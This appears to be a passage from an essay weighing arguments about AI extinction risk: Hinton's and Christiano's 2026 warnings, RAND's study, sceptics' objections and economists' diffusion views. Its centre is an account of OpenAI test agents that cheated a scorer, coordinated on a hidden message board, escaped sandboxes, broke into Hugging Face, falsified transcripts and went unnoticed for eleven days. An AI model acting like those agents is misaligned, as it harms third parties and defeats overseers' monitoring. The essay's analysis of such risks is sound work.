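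That claim about present systems needs more support than any other part of the argument. Omohundro and Bostrom's reasoning applies to a system that pursues one goal without limit and gives no weight to anything else. A traveller who needs to reach an airport doesn't try to seize the airline, because she has other wishes, will settle for a good enough flight and doesn't want to go to prison. Chatbots learn from human writing and then from human ratings, and they may pick up similar restraints. Training might produce a single overriding goal or a jumble of habits that includes doing as people ask, and no one can tell which by logic alone. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023), who included Hinton, warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous AI, but acknowledged that researchers did not agree on exactly how such risks arise.

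### Hinton's proposals and forecasts in 2026

If people can't keep control of an AI far more intelligent than they are, they can still try to make it care about them. Hinton's model for this is a mother and her baby, the only clear case he sees of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The baby gets its way because evolution gave the mother instincts that make its crying hard to ignore. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he also worried that AI is advancing too fast for people to learn how to coexist with it.

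Under the proposal, an AI with something like a mother's concern would still have the subgoals of surviving and having influence, but it would use both for the people in its care. Omohundro's argument implies that a system that cares about something has a reason to keep caring about it, so the AI would also resist any attempt to remove that concern.

Nobody yet knows how to train such concern into a system or check that it is there, and even a system that had it would not leave people in charge. Hinton told The Atlantic that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it, but that something so much smarter than us would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". If people could never take control back, the loss would count as existential even though everyone survived.

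His policy proposals are more conventional. On 16 September he took part in a closed briefing for senators in Washington and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. Ma reports that he wants the government to have independent evaluators test models and thinks regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. In November he told The Guardian that before AI companies release a model, they should have to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that it does more good than harm, as drug companies do for the American Food and Drug Administration. The alternative, he said, is to treat AI as governments treated thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects and whose makers released it first and faced lawsuits later.

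The comparison with drugs works best for ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, which show up in a trial if enough people take part. It works less well for the danger that worries Hinton most, because a system that behaves well only while it expects to be caught would pass the trial. A rule about release also wouldn't cover models that a company keeps for its own research, and that is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

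In the Guardian interview, Hinton also predicted that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl", and said that the shock might make world leaders pay attention, according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. The Hungarian news site 444 explains that he meant a worldwide power cut caused by an AI attack, or a hack that stopped the global payment system for a week. He compared the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which served as a warning. He expects humanity to recover from the event, so this is a forecast of catastrophe, not extinction. Anyone can check it at the end of 2027, but neither outcome would prove whether extinction is likely.

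His tone that month depended on the question. He told The Guardian that he was not a "doomer" and that his gut feeling was that "we're still in control". *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that when Channel 4 News asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind, he saw "a significant chance of that" but added that people could still do a lot to prevent it. These answers are compatible if the chance is something like one in ten. Echoing his maternal proposal, he also told Channel 4 that companies should train AI to behave well instead of pursuing its goals at any cost, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

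### Paul Christiano's lectures in Toronto

Christiano gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, and Hinton introduced him. When Christiano announced in September that he had changed his view, Semafor noted that he had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and researchers to make it safe. He also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that month, but in Toronto he spoke only for himself.

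He opened by claiming that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He said anyone who then tried to stop the AI systems, even a president, would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the American military. He qualified this in the transcript *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026), saying that he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to count, so any number is a subjective opinion. He saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months, but placed much of the risk beyond three years.

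He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so the remark, taken literally, implies a lifetime risk from AI of more than 25%. Along with his September estimate of 15% within three years, he gave one of 4% within a single year, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The figures measure different things, but they are compatible because a lifetime is much longer than three years.

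Christiano's explanation of why AI might try to take over addresses the weak point in Hinton's argument. Companies increasingly train agents by letting them attempt a task, scoring the result and strengthening whatever behaviour came before a high score. If a trick fools the scorer, training strengthens the trick. Christiano argues that this produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This supports Hinton's argument better than the paper clip story does, because it describes a process that companies use and can study.

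It still does not show that a system would want to run the world. Christiano relied heavily on the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. He thinks the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. But he also noted that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Hinton's conclusion depends most on those two features. Christiano expects stronger agents to acquire them, and he may be right, but so far that is an extrapolation.

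In the second lecture, which was about speed, Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety test that uses freelance jobs of about ten hours each. AI systems now completed around 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. He also claimed that AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October than there had been in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in AI research. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he conceded that AI research is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power. He put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, though he had little confidence in the data.

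He then described the advantages AI systems might have in a conflict, including hacking, political persuasion, control of drones and robots, and new weapons. At a press briefing in October, he had said there was a real chance that within six to eighteen months humanity would find it very hard to defeat AI systems "if they wanted to" fight, as BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports. That claim is about what the systems could do, and whether they would want to fight is a separate question.

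In the last lecture he called for shared safety standards, international coordination and more openness from companies, and said that developers should probably slow down now. He doesn't expect training on human feedback to keep working as systems become more capable, and he puts the chance that his research centre will find a replacement for it closer to 10% than 50%.

Hinton called the lectures terrifying. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) reports that he said on 11 November that he had been the one scaring people by telling them AI might surpass them within ten years, and that Christiano was now talking about eighteen months. He planned to pass this on two days later in Dublin, where he was due to address the leaders of the 27 European Union countries. A post on X announced that Christiano had convinced him that eighteen months was possible, but Hinton's own words report the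 estimate without quite adopting it. Linda Ikeji's Blog's *AI could wipe out humans in the next three years* (2026) quotes him as saying that he now thinks machines much more intelligent than people are "very close", but he gave no new date. Since his extra alarm came from Christiano, it is not independent confirmation of Christiano's view.

### From a hostile system to extinction

An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during one, or soon afterwards if people could no longer keep their environment habitable. In May 2025, researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines what more it would take to kill everyone.

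Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, too scattered and too adaptable. They tried to disprove it with three scenarios, which The Sociable lists as nuclear war, engineered disease and malicious changes to the climate. The team used structured reasoning to judge what would be physically possible, without estimating its probability, and counted a scenario as extinction only if nobody survived.

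Nuclear war fails that test in RAND's analysis. Even if every existing warhead exploded, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold, dark years afterwards. The team also concluded that AI could not at present cause nuclear weapons to be used, because the systems that command them have strict safeguards. Gulf News reports RAND's caveat that this could change if governments build AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI gains unauthorised access.

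Vermeer considers disease a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. But a disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places, and an attacker who wanted extinction would have to find them. RAND noted that AI could transform the design of pathogens, but in its scenario people planned and carried out the attack. Ordinary warming would leave some regions habitable, but deliberately releasing gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide might not. Producing enough of those gases would take a huge industrial effort that would be hard to hide.

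In all three cases, RAND found that an AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the physical systems that do the damage, be able to deceive people or win their help for long enough, and be able to keep running after the people who maintain it are gone. Vermeer concludes that extinction is possible but extremely difficult. He favours stronger safety measures and planning for the risks, but doesn't want to stop AI research.

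The study is a good answer to the idea that a clever program could kill everyone suddenly or by accident, but a weaker one to Hinton and Christiano, because it mostly covers how an AI could destroy a humanity that is still in charge and able to resist. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, made this objection in its reply to RAND. It argued that once people have lost control, an AI could make some of them act against the rest and would have no need to hurry. The 800,000 survivors would matter much less if nobody was left to organise a defence and the AI had centuries to look for them.

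Hawking's anthill example also casts doubt on RAND's first requirement, that the system must aim at extinction. A system that took over farmland, water and energy for its own purposes could make the Earth uninhabitable without that aim. It would still need to control an enormous amount of physical equipment.

The requirement to survive without people is harder to avoid, and Hinton's own reasoning supports it. A system that values its survival has good reason not to kill the people who run its power stations and make its chips. Hinton said in 2023 that AI might keep us around for a while to do that work, "but after that, maybe not". The subgoal of survival, which makes such a system dangerous, would therefore also protect people until robots could mine, build and repair well enough to replace them.

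## Objections from other AI researchers and the evidence from AI incidents

RAND studied what an AI would need to kill everyone once it was trying to. Many AI researchers think events would never get that far. Some expect machines to stay less capable than Hinton fears, or to have no interest in power, and others expect people to notice trouble early and correct it. For years both sides argued mostly from analogies. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which Christiano cited in Toronto, now provides some evidence on several of these objections.

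### Whether AI will be capable enough, and whether it would seek power

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. LeCun argues that this method won't produce human-level intelligence, because a system trained mostly on text never acquires a good enough model of the physical world to plan actions in it. He founded a company, AMI Labs, to try a different approach.

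If LeCun is right, the danger is more delayed than removed, since a superintelligence built by his own method would raise the same questions about control. His objection also depends on which abilities make a system dangerous. A machine that was excellent at hacking and persuasion could do enormous harm even if it was very bad at physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. But killing everyone would take a great deal of physical work, so his doubt is stronger when applied to extinction.

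LeCun also argues that the drive to dominate is not part of intelligence, and that people have it because they evolved as social animals that competed for rank, a history machines don't share. But under the subgoal argument, an agent may seek control because control helps with its task, so LeCun can be right about the drive and still be wrong about the danger. He answers that engineers will give machines goals and limits that keep them obedient, which leaves open whether engineers know how to do that reliably. Axios reports that he considers any p(doom) a wild guess, but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

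Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in a 2024 interview that she didn't believe a superintelligence would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). Hinton would reply that a system can understand a value without acting on it.

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, rejects nearly every step of the argument. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion), he says that intelligence is a judgment, like beauty, and not a quantity in which machines can overtake people. Passing a bar exam, for example, does not make a program a competent lawyer. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar objection. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander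 replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still.

Alexander's reply is enough to answer this point, because the warning depends only on systems being better than people at certain things, such as planning, hacking and persuasion, and not on a single scale of intelligence. Pinker also argues that any intelligent system can learn about the world only as fast as it can observe and experiment. This is harder to answer. It is a general form of the argument that a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow recursive self-improvement.

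Kaplan also says that nearly every real process settles into a steady state, so self-improvement can't run away. He is probably right that it would level off eventually. But a plateau protects people only if it comes at or below the human level, and his argument gives no reason to expect that. If computer chess has levelled off, it did so far above the best human players.

### Fixing faults as they appear

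Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found Google's deep-learning team, replied to the one-sentence statement of May 2023 about a week after it appeared. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He agreed that new technologies regularly set off panics, such as fears that lifts caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies.

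Past false alarms are a good reason to start out sceptical, but they can't show what is wrong with a particular argument. Ng acknowledged that scientists he respected shared this fear. He felt obliged to keep an open mind and planned to interview people who took the risk seriously.

Ng has also compared AI with aviation. Early aircraft crashed often, and engineers made flying safe by finding and fixing the fault behind each crash. He expects AI to become safer in the same way. This seems right for most of AI's faults, and companies already work this way. Engineers could learn from plane crashes because the people outside the plane survived, but Swoboda and colleagues argue that humanity would probably get only one chance with superintelligence.

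Ng's comparison could still hold if smaller accidents come first and resemble the large one closely enough for engineers to learn from them. Their repairs would also have to work.

### Chances to intervene

In July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in detail in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people would have time to intervene. The four researchers, from Google and two universities in Montreal, accepted for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible. They found that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing the environment, and that superior intelligence is not the deciding factor. When plants spread and diversified in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, they changed the atmosphere and may have helped to wipe out three quarters of all species, including many that were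 presumably more intelligent than plants.

They argue that AI fits none of these cases at present. It doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. A superintelligence would see that it needed people much as people need the plants that make oxygen. It could do without people only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and people could reconsider at each step. It couldn't hunt people unless somebody gave it weapons. Since "data centers do not build themselves", people also control AI's effect on the climate.

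The dependence on people is real, and RAND found the same obstacle. But the Devonian example also supports the other side, because the plants did their damage without hostility or intelligence. People also have commercial reasons to automate mines and factories, and they can do so without asking whether each new robot brings them closer to being dispensable.

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers at European universities, reconstruct this reasoning as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

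1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after events had passed several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after a superintelligence is built are weak. Such a system could make money on financial markets, shape public opinion, hack into weapons facilities and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off.

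That reply partly follows from the definition of superintelligence, since a system far better than people at persuasion and planning will usually beat them. But a real system might be far better at hacking than at running a copper mine, and even with money from the stock market, it would still have to pay human miners for some time.

They think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is a more promising checkpoint, but it would work only if people recognised that they were about to build something dangerous and competing developers agreed to stop. They doubt that either would happen. New abilities have surprised developers before, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. (One of the paper's authors works for that institute.) The second doubt is now slightly weaker, because OpenAI paused the trial-and-error stage of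 training for the latest models it meant to release after the July incident, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But a temporary pause by one company is much less than an agreement among rivals.

### Whether the warning distracts from other harms

Richards and colleagues think extinction by AI is very unlikely, though they don't claim it is impossible. They compare the case for making it a global priority to Pascal's wager, which says that it is rational to believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so by this reasoning even the most remote danger would outrank every other problem. They add that governments can pass only a limited number of laws and already spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids.

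The comparison with Pascal is a good objection to anyone who relies on infinite losses. It doesn't work against Hubinger's estimate, because a one-in-ten chance of death is a serious risk even if the losses are finite. The disagreement is about how likely extinction is, and the comparison assumes an answer to that.

The worry about limited attention underlies what Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies frame that debate around the future, and leads politicians to focus on future AI. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy.

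The paper finds the argument mostly unsupported. The release of ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than talk of extinction does, and executives dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries too. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. Attention to one risk can also increase attention to others. The paper accepts that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

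Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, when few legislators took extinction seriously. A 2026 Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, describes politicians rushing to propose restrictions on AI research, and argues that the alarm distracts from job losses and the environmental damage done by data centres. Distraction may therefore be a larger problem now than when Swoboda and colleagues looked for it. Even if it is, that would not show that the warning is false, and neither does Stilgoe's objection.

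### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a round of experiments with ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and intended them to work alone.

OpenAI later invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include the reasoning that the models write before they act. Investigators mostly rely on this written reasoning when they say that an agent believed or wanted something.

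Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. One found a way to leave messages that other agents could read, and asked for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and eventually about 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on this message board, so the impossible tasks contributed a lot to what followed.

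The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a published description of the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got each answer. Hundreds of them tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. On 11 July the agents began a large-scale break-in at Hugging Face to look for clues in the data stored there, and about 700 eventually took part. They ran their own commands on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

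The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers. The agents could have submitted what they had days earlier and received the same score.

The agents had become fairly well organised by then. One acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance at their task but teach the group something. The agents also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause.

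Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period quickly joined in. OpenAI describes some agents that refused. It also describes one that first reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead without the authority to give one.

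People were slow to notice the problem. Agents in earlier training runs began leaving notes for each other on 12 May. An OpenAI team saw some of the notes in late May, but the leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July didn't know how important they were. Their repairs removed the weaknesses they had found and happened to wipe the agents' message board, but agents had set up another by 8 July. Hugging Face cut the attackers off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, by which time agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the alarm to the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

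Swoboda and colleagues quote Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice if an AI was trying to kill everyone, and then turn off the computers. He has since become more worried, mainly about malicious use. In July people did notice and turn the agents off, but OpenAI took eleven days from the first message on the new board to do so, and the victim noticed before OpenAI did. The evidence for Ng's view is also mixed, because OpenAI learned a great deal from an accident that killed nobody, but its first repair held for only about three days.

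The independent investigation also has limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential material, though the investigators say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They noticed no lies from the agents but were not confident that they would have caught them.

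The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* lists further incidents, including hacks of four companies by Anthropic's agents and one by Meta's. Researchers also say that OpenAI's agents uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code, but OpenAI calls this benign. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. They link to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on unsanctioned behaviour in cyber tests. The problem therefore extends beyond one company, though OpenAI's case and the British one both arose in hacking tests.

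### A badly run test or a warning

Kaplan thinks the public has misunderstood what happened. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he says that OpenAI turned off its safety controls, which he considers reasonable for a test, like cutting a car's brake line to see what happens, but then ran the test in an environment that failed completely. He calls the company's conduct "incompetence and negligence". He objects to describing the event as a thousand AIs conspiring, because OpenAI was running one program many times in parallel. He wouldn't rule out extinction by AI but put it in the same category as an alien landing, and in Lehmann's *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026) he called the idea of machines rising up to wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense".

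Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, agrees with much of this. She says that basic engineering practice could have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

OpenAI's own account supports them on several points. It had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products or run its main monitoring system on these tests. It found that the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the same incident.

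A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring at this scale. Suppose, using invented rates, that one agent in ten would attack infrastructure without the safeguards and one in a thousand would with them. A batch of 20,000 agents would still include 20 that would attack, and a single agent started the message board.

Kaplan is nearly right that the agents were copies of one program, since an internal research model accounted for about 95% of those in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. But copies share tendencies, so a fault in one is likely to be a fault in thousands, which may help explain why so many joined. The failed sandbox explains only how the agents got out. Nobody had told them to work together or to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions limited them to the specified weakness. OpenAI traces that behaviour to training. It found that cheating by probing the test environment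 became more common during one training run, which had rewarded it. It thinks the unauthorised messages came from training in which agents are supposed to cooperate.

The sceptical reading resembles what Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human failings such as carelessness or greed, so reducing those failings would reduce the risk. Since we have good reasons to reduce them anyway, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover. The Los Angeles Times column comes close to this argument in its claim that people should worry about the humans and not the machines.

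Swoboda and colleagues accept that curbing human failings would prevent many serious harms, but not that this makes the study of AI takeover unnecessary. The first premise, that the harms come from human failings, is either doubtful or empty. Researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If that also counts as a human failing, then so does every accident with any technology, and the premise is no help in deciding what to do. People may also be unable to curb their failings enough. The last step is the weakest, because deciding which failings matter most may require studying the extreme cases.

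The July incident supports this view. OpenAI's staff made ordinary mistakes, such as not passing on what a team had seen in May. But the company's remedies include teaching models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. Choosing those remedies required studying how the agents behaved.

People who were already worried took the case as a warning. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that his fear of humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*). He was alarmed that the agents communicated and seemed selfless. The selflessness may be less remarkable than it sounds, because many of the agents asked to volunteer had very little to give up. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents who recruited volunteers often approached those with little computing budget left, and told some that they had no chance of a valid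 score anyway.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to The Nation. She stressed in Planned Obsolescence that this was a personal view, and called the case a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. Nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, so the 50% is best read as an expression of alarm. Her reason for concern is more useful than the figure, because she thinks future groups of agents could hide their tracks better.

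Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a position between the two. Its two authors, who claim no expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but point out that software doesn't need to be autonomous to do terrible damage.

### Motives, concealment and shutdown

No evidence from July shows that the agents were trying to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent he studied "wasn’t trying to break things" and was fairly cautious (Fortune, 2026). The agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst examples he found, an agent submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description. But the investigators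 had agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so their report can't rule that out.

This result counts against some of the earlier objections. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group later. That is close to what the subgoal argument predicts, though on a small scale. LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, but the agents did this without showing any sign of one. The incident also casts doubt on Mitchell's belief that a superintelligence would care about human values, because these models could state the relevant rule and still broke it, although a far more intelligent system might not behave like them.

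The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by experts from many countries, concluded in February that current systems could not cause a loss of control, but that was before these incidents. The July case gives some idea of how far the agents had got with each of the abilities that, according to Axios, AI systems would have to improve greatly before they could cause one.

| Ability | What happened in July 2026 |
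|---|---|
| Long-term autonomous planning | Agents ran joint projects for days, with much duplication and conflict |
| Hiding actions | Agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, in small tests that were easy to spot |
| Evading oversight | OpenAI took eleven days to notice, but was not using its main monitoring system |
| Gaining access to real-world systems | Agents broke into servers at Hugging Face and OpenAI |
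| Resisting shutdown | OpenAI's account describes no attempt to resist |

The report's conclusion still seems right for these systems. The agents gained more access than many people would have expected, but made no serious attempt to keep control of what they had taken. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at once when their runs ended, for reasons the investigators don't know, and the attack soon faded. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that did most of the damage.

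This did not show whether more capable agents would resist shutdown, because these agents had no evident reason to. An agent that expects its run to end anyway loses little by being switched off. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. A test of resistance to shutdown would need agents that would lose something by being shut down, in a setting where the people in charge could be sure of stopping them.

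## Why many economists expect AI to be absorbed like earlier technologies

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a company's own tests, whereas economists mostly study what happens later, when hospitals, law firms and factories start to use a new system. Their evidence comes from earlier technologies that took decades to change how people worked. Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen* reports a common view among economists that past predictions of job losses from mechanisation, automation and digital technology were all wrong, and that people usually underestimate how many new jobs will appear.

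AI researchers have made bad forecasts too. In *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda*, published in Mint, Daron Acemoglu recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. But these failed forecasts help us predict AI's future only if whatever slowed the earlier technologies will also slow AI.

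### Why electricity and computers took so long

Acemoglu, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares AI with electricity. In a recent essay that Inc. Russia summarises, he notes that central power stations opened in New York and London in 1881, but only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s.

Factories were slow to gain from electricity, and laying cables took up only part of that time. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to every machine. The first owners to electrify usually replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else, so they gained little. The large gains came once engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and stop one without stopping the others. But this often required a new building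 and new habits, and an owner with a working factory had little reason to pull it down. The economic historian Paul David, who drew attention to this delay in 1990, found that productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s.

David was trying to explain why the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, as Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize for his work on growth, had remarked in 1987. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, more than twenty years after the first microprocessor went on sale. Here too, firms had to reorganise first. A shop that typed its paper order forms into a computer saved a little time, while one whose tills ordered new stock automatically needed fewer clerks and less storage.

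Acemoglu thinks AI may spread even more slowly than electricity, because firms must divide tasks between models and people, retrain specialists and rethink what they want from the technology. The comparison has an obvious weakness, though, because workplaces need no new wiring for AI, which arrives over the internet on computers people already own. Unlike an electric motor, AI may also help with the reorganising.

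### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest version of the diffusion argument for AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider growth in use, which may require changes to firms, social norms and laws.

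Even if an AI model reads contracts well, a software company still has to build it into a tool that works with a law firm's files, and a lawyer has to choose the tool and learn when to trust it. The firm may then have to stop charging by the hour, find another way to train its junior lawyers and settle who is liable for a missed clause. A better model makes the tool quicker to build but does little to speed up the changes within the firm.

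Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" and compare it with electricity, but they still expect its effects to be profound. In slides for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects these effects to unfold over decades. Economists have taken up the argument too, and Batabyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it compelling.

A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology warns that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Most American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but only 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11%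 the year before. Institutions can be even slower to change. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved can see the problems the delay causes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and recommends resilience as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks", according to the outline that Stephens reproduces in *AI as Normal Technology*. Resilience means that institutions prepare to react quickly to harm they did not foresee, instead of trying to predict or prevent all of it. For example, a hospital that can work on paper for a week will survive a cyberattack whether a person or an AI agent launched it.

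This is sensible advice for disasters that leave survivors, but resilience can't help after extinction, so their answer to that danger has to come from another part of the essay. They think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is incoherent. They also argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard", because many of the limits on an AI system's power should lie outside it, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. For instance, a bank that requires two human signatures for every large transfer restricts an AI equally, however capable it is.

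The events of July 2026 partly tested that claim. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes, which were external limits. Better sandboxes might have contained them, but if one of the world's leading laboratories can get this wrong, control is harder in practice than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

Their case also looks dated on recursive self-improvement. They wrote in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to it, and that it would not produce superintelligence anyway because better design can't overcome outside obstacles. They conceded in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement does happen. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that the process has now partly begun.

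A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu put a number on AI's likely effect in 2024, in a paper whose published version is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). He estimated the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, with a single multiplication:

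TFP gain = share of GDP from the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

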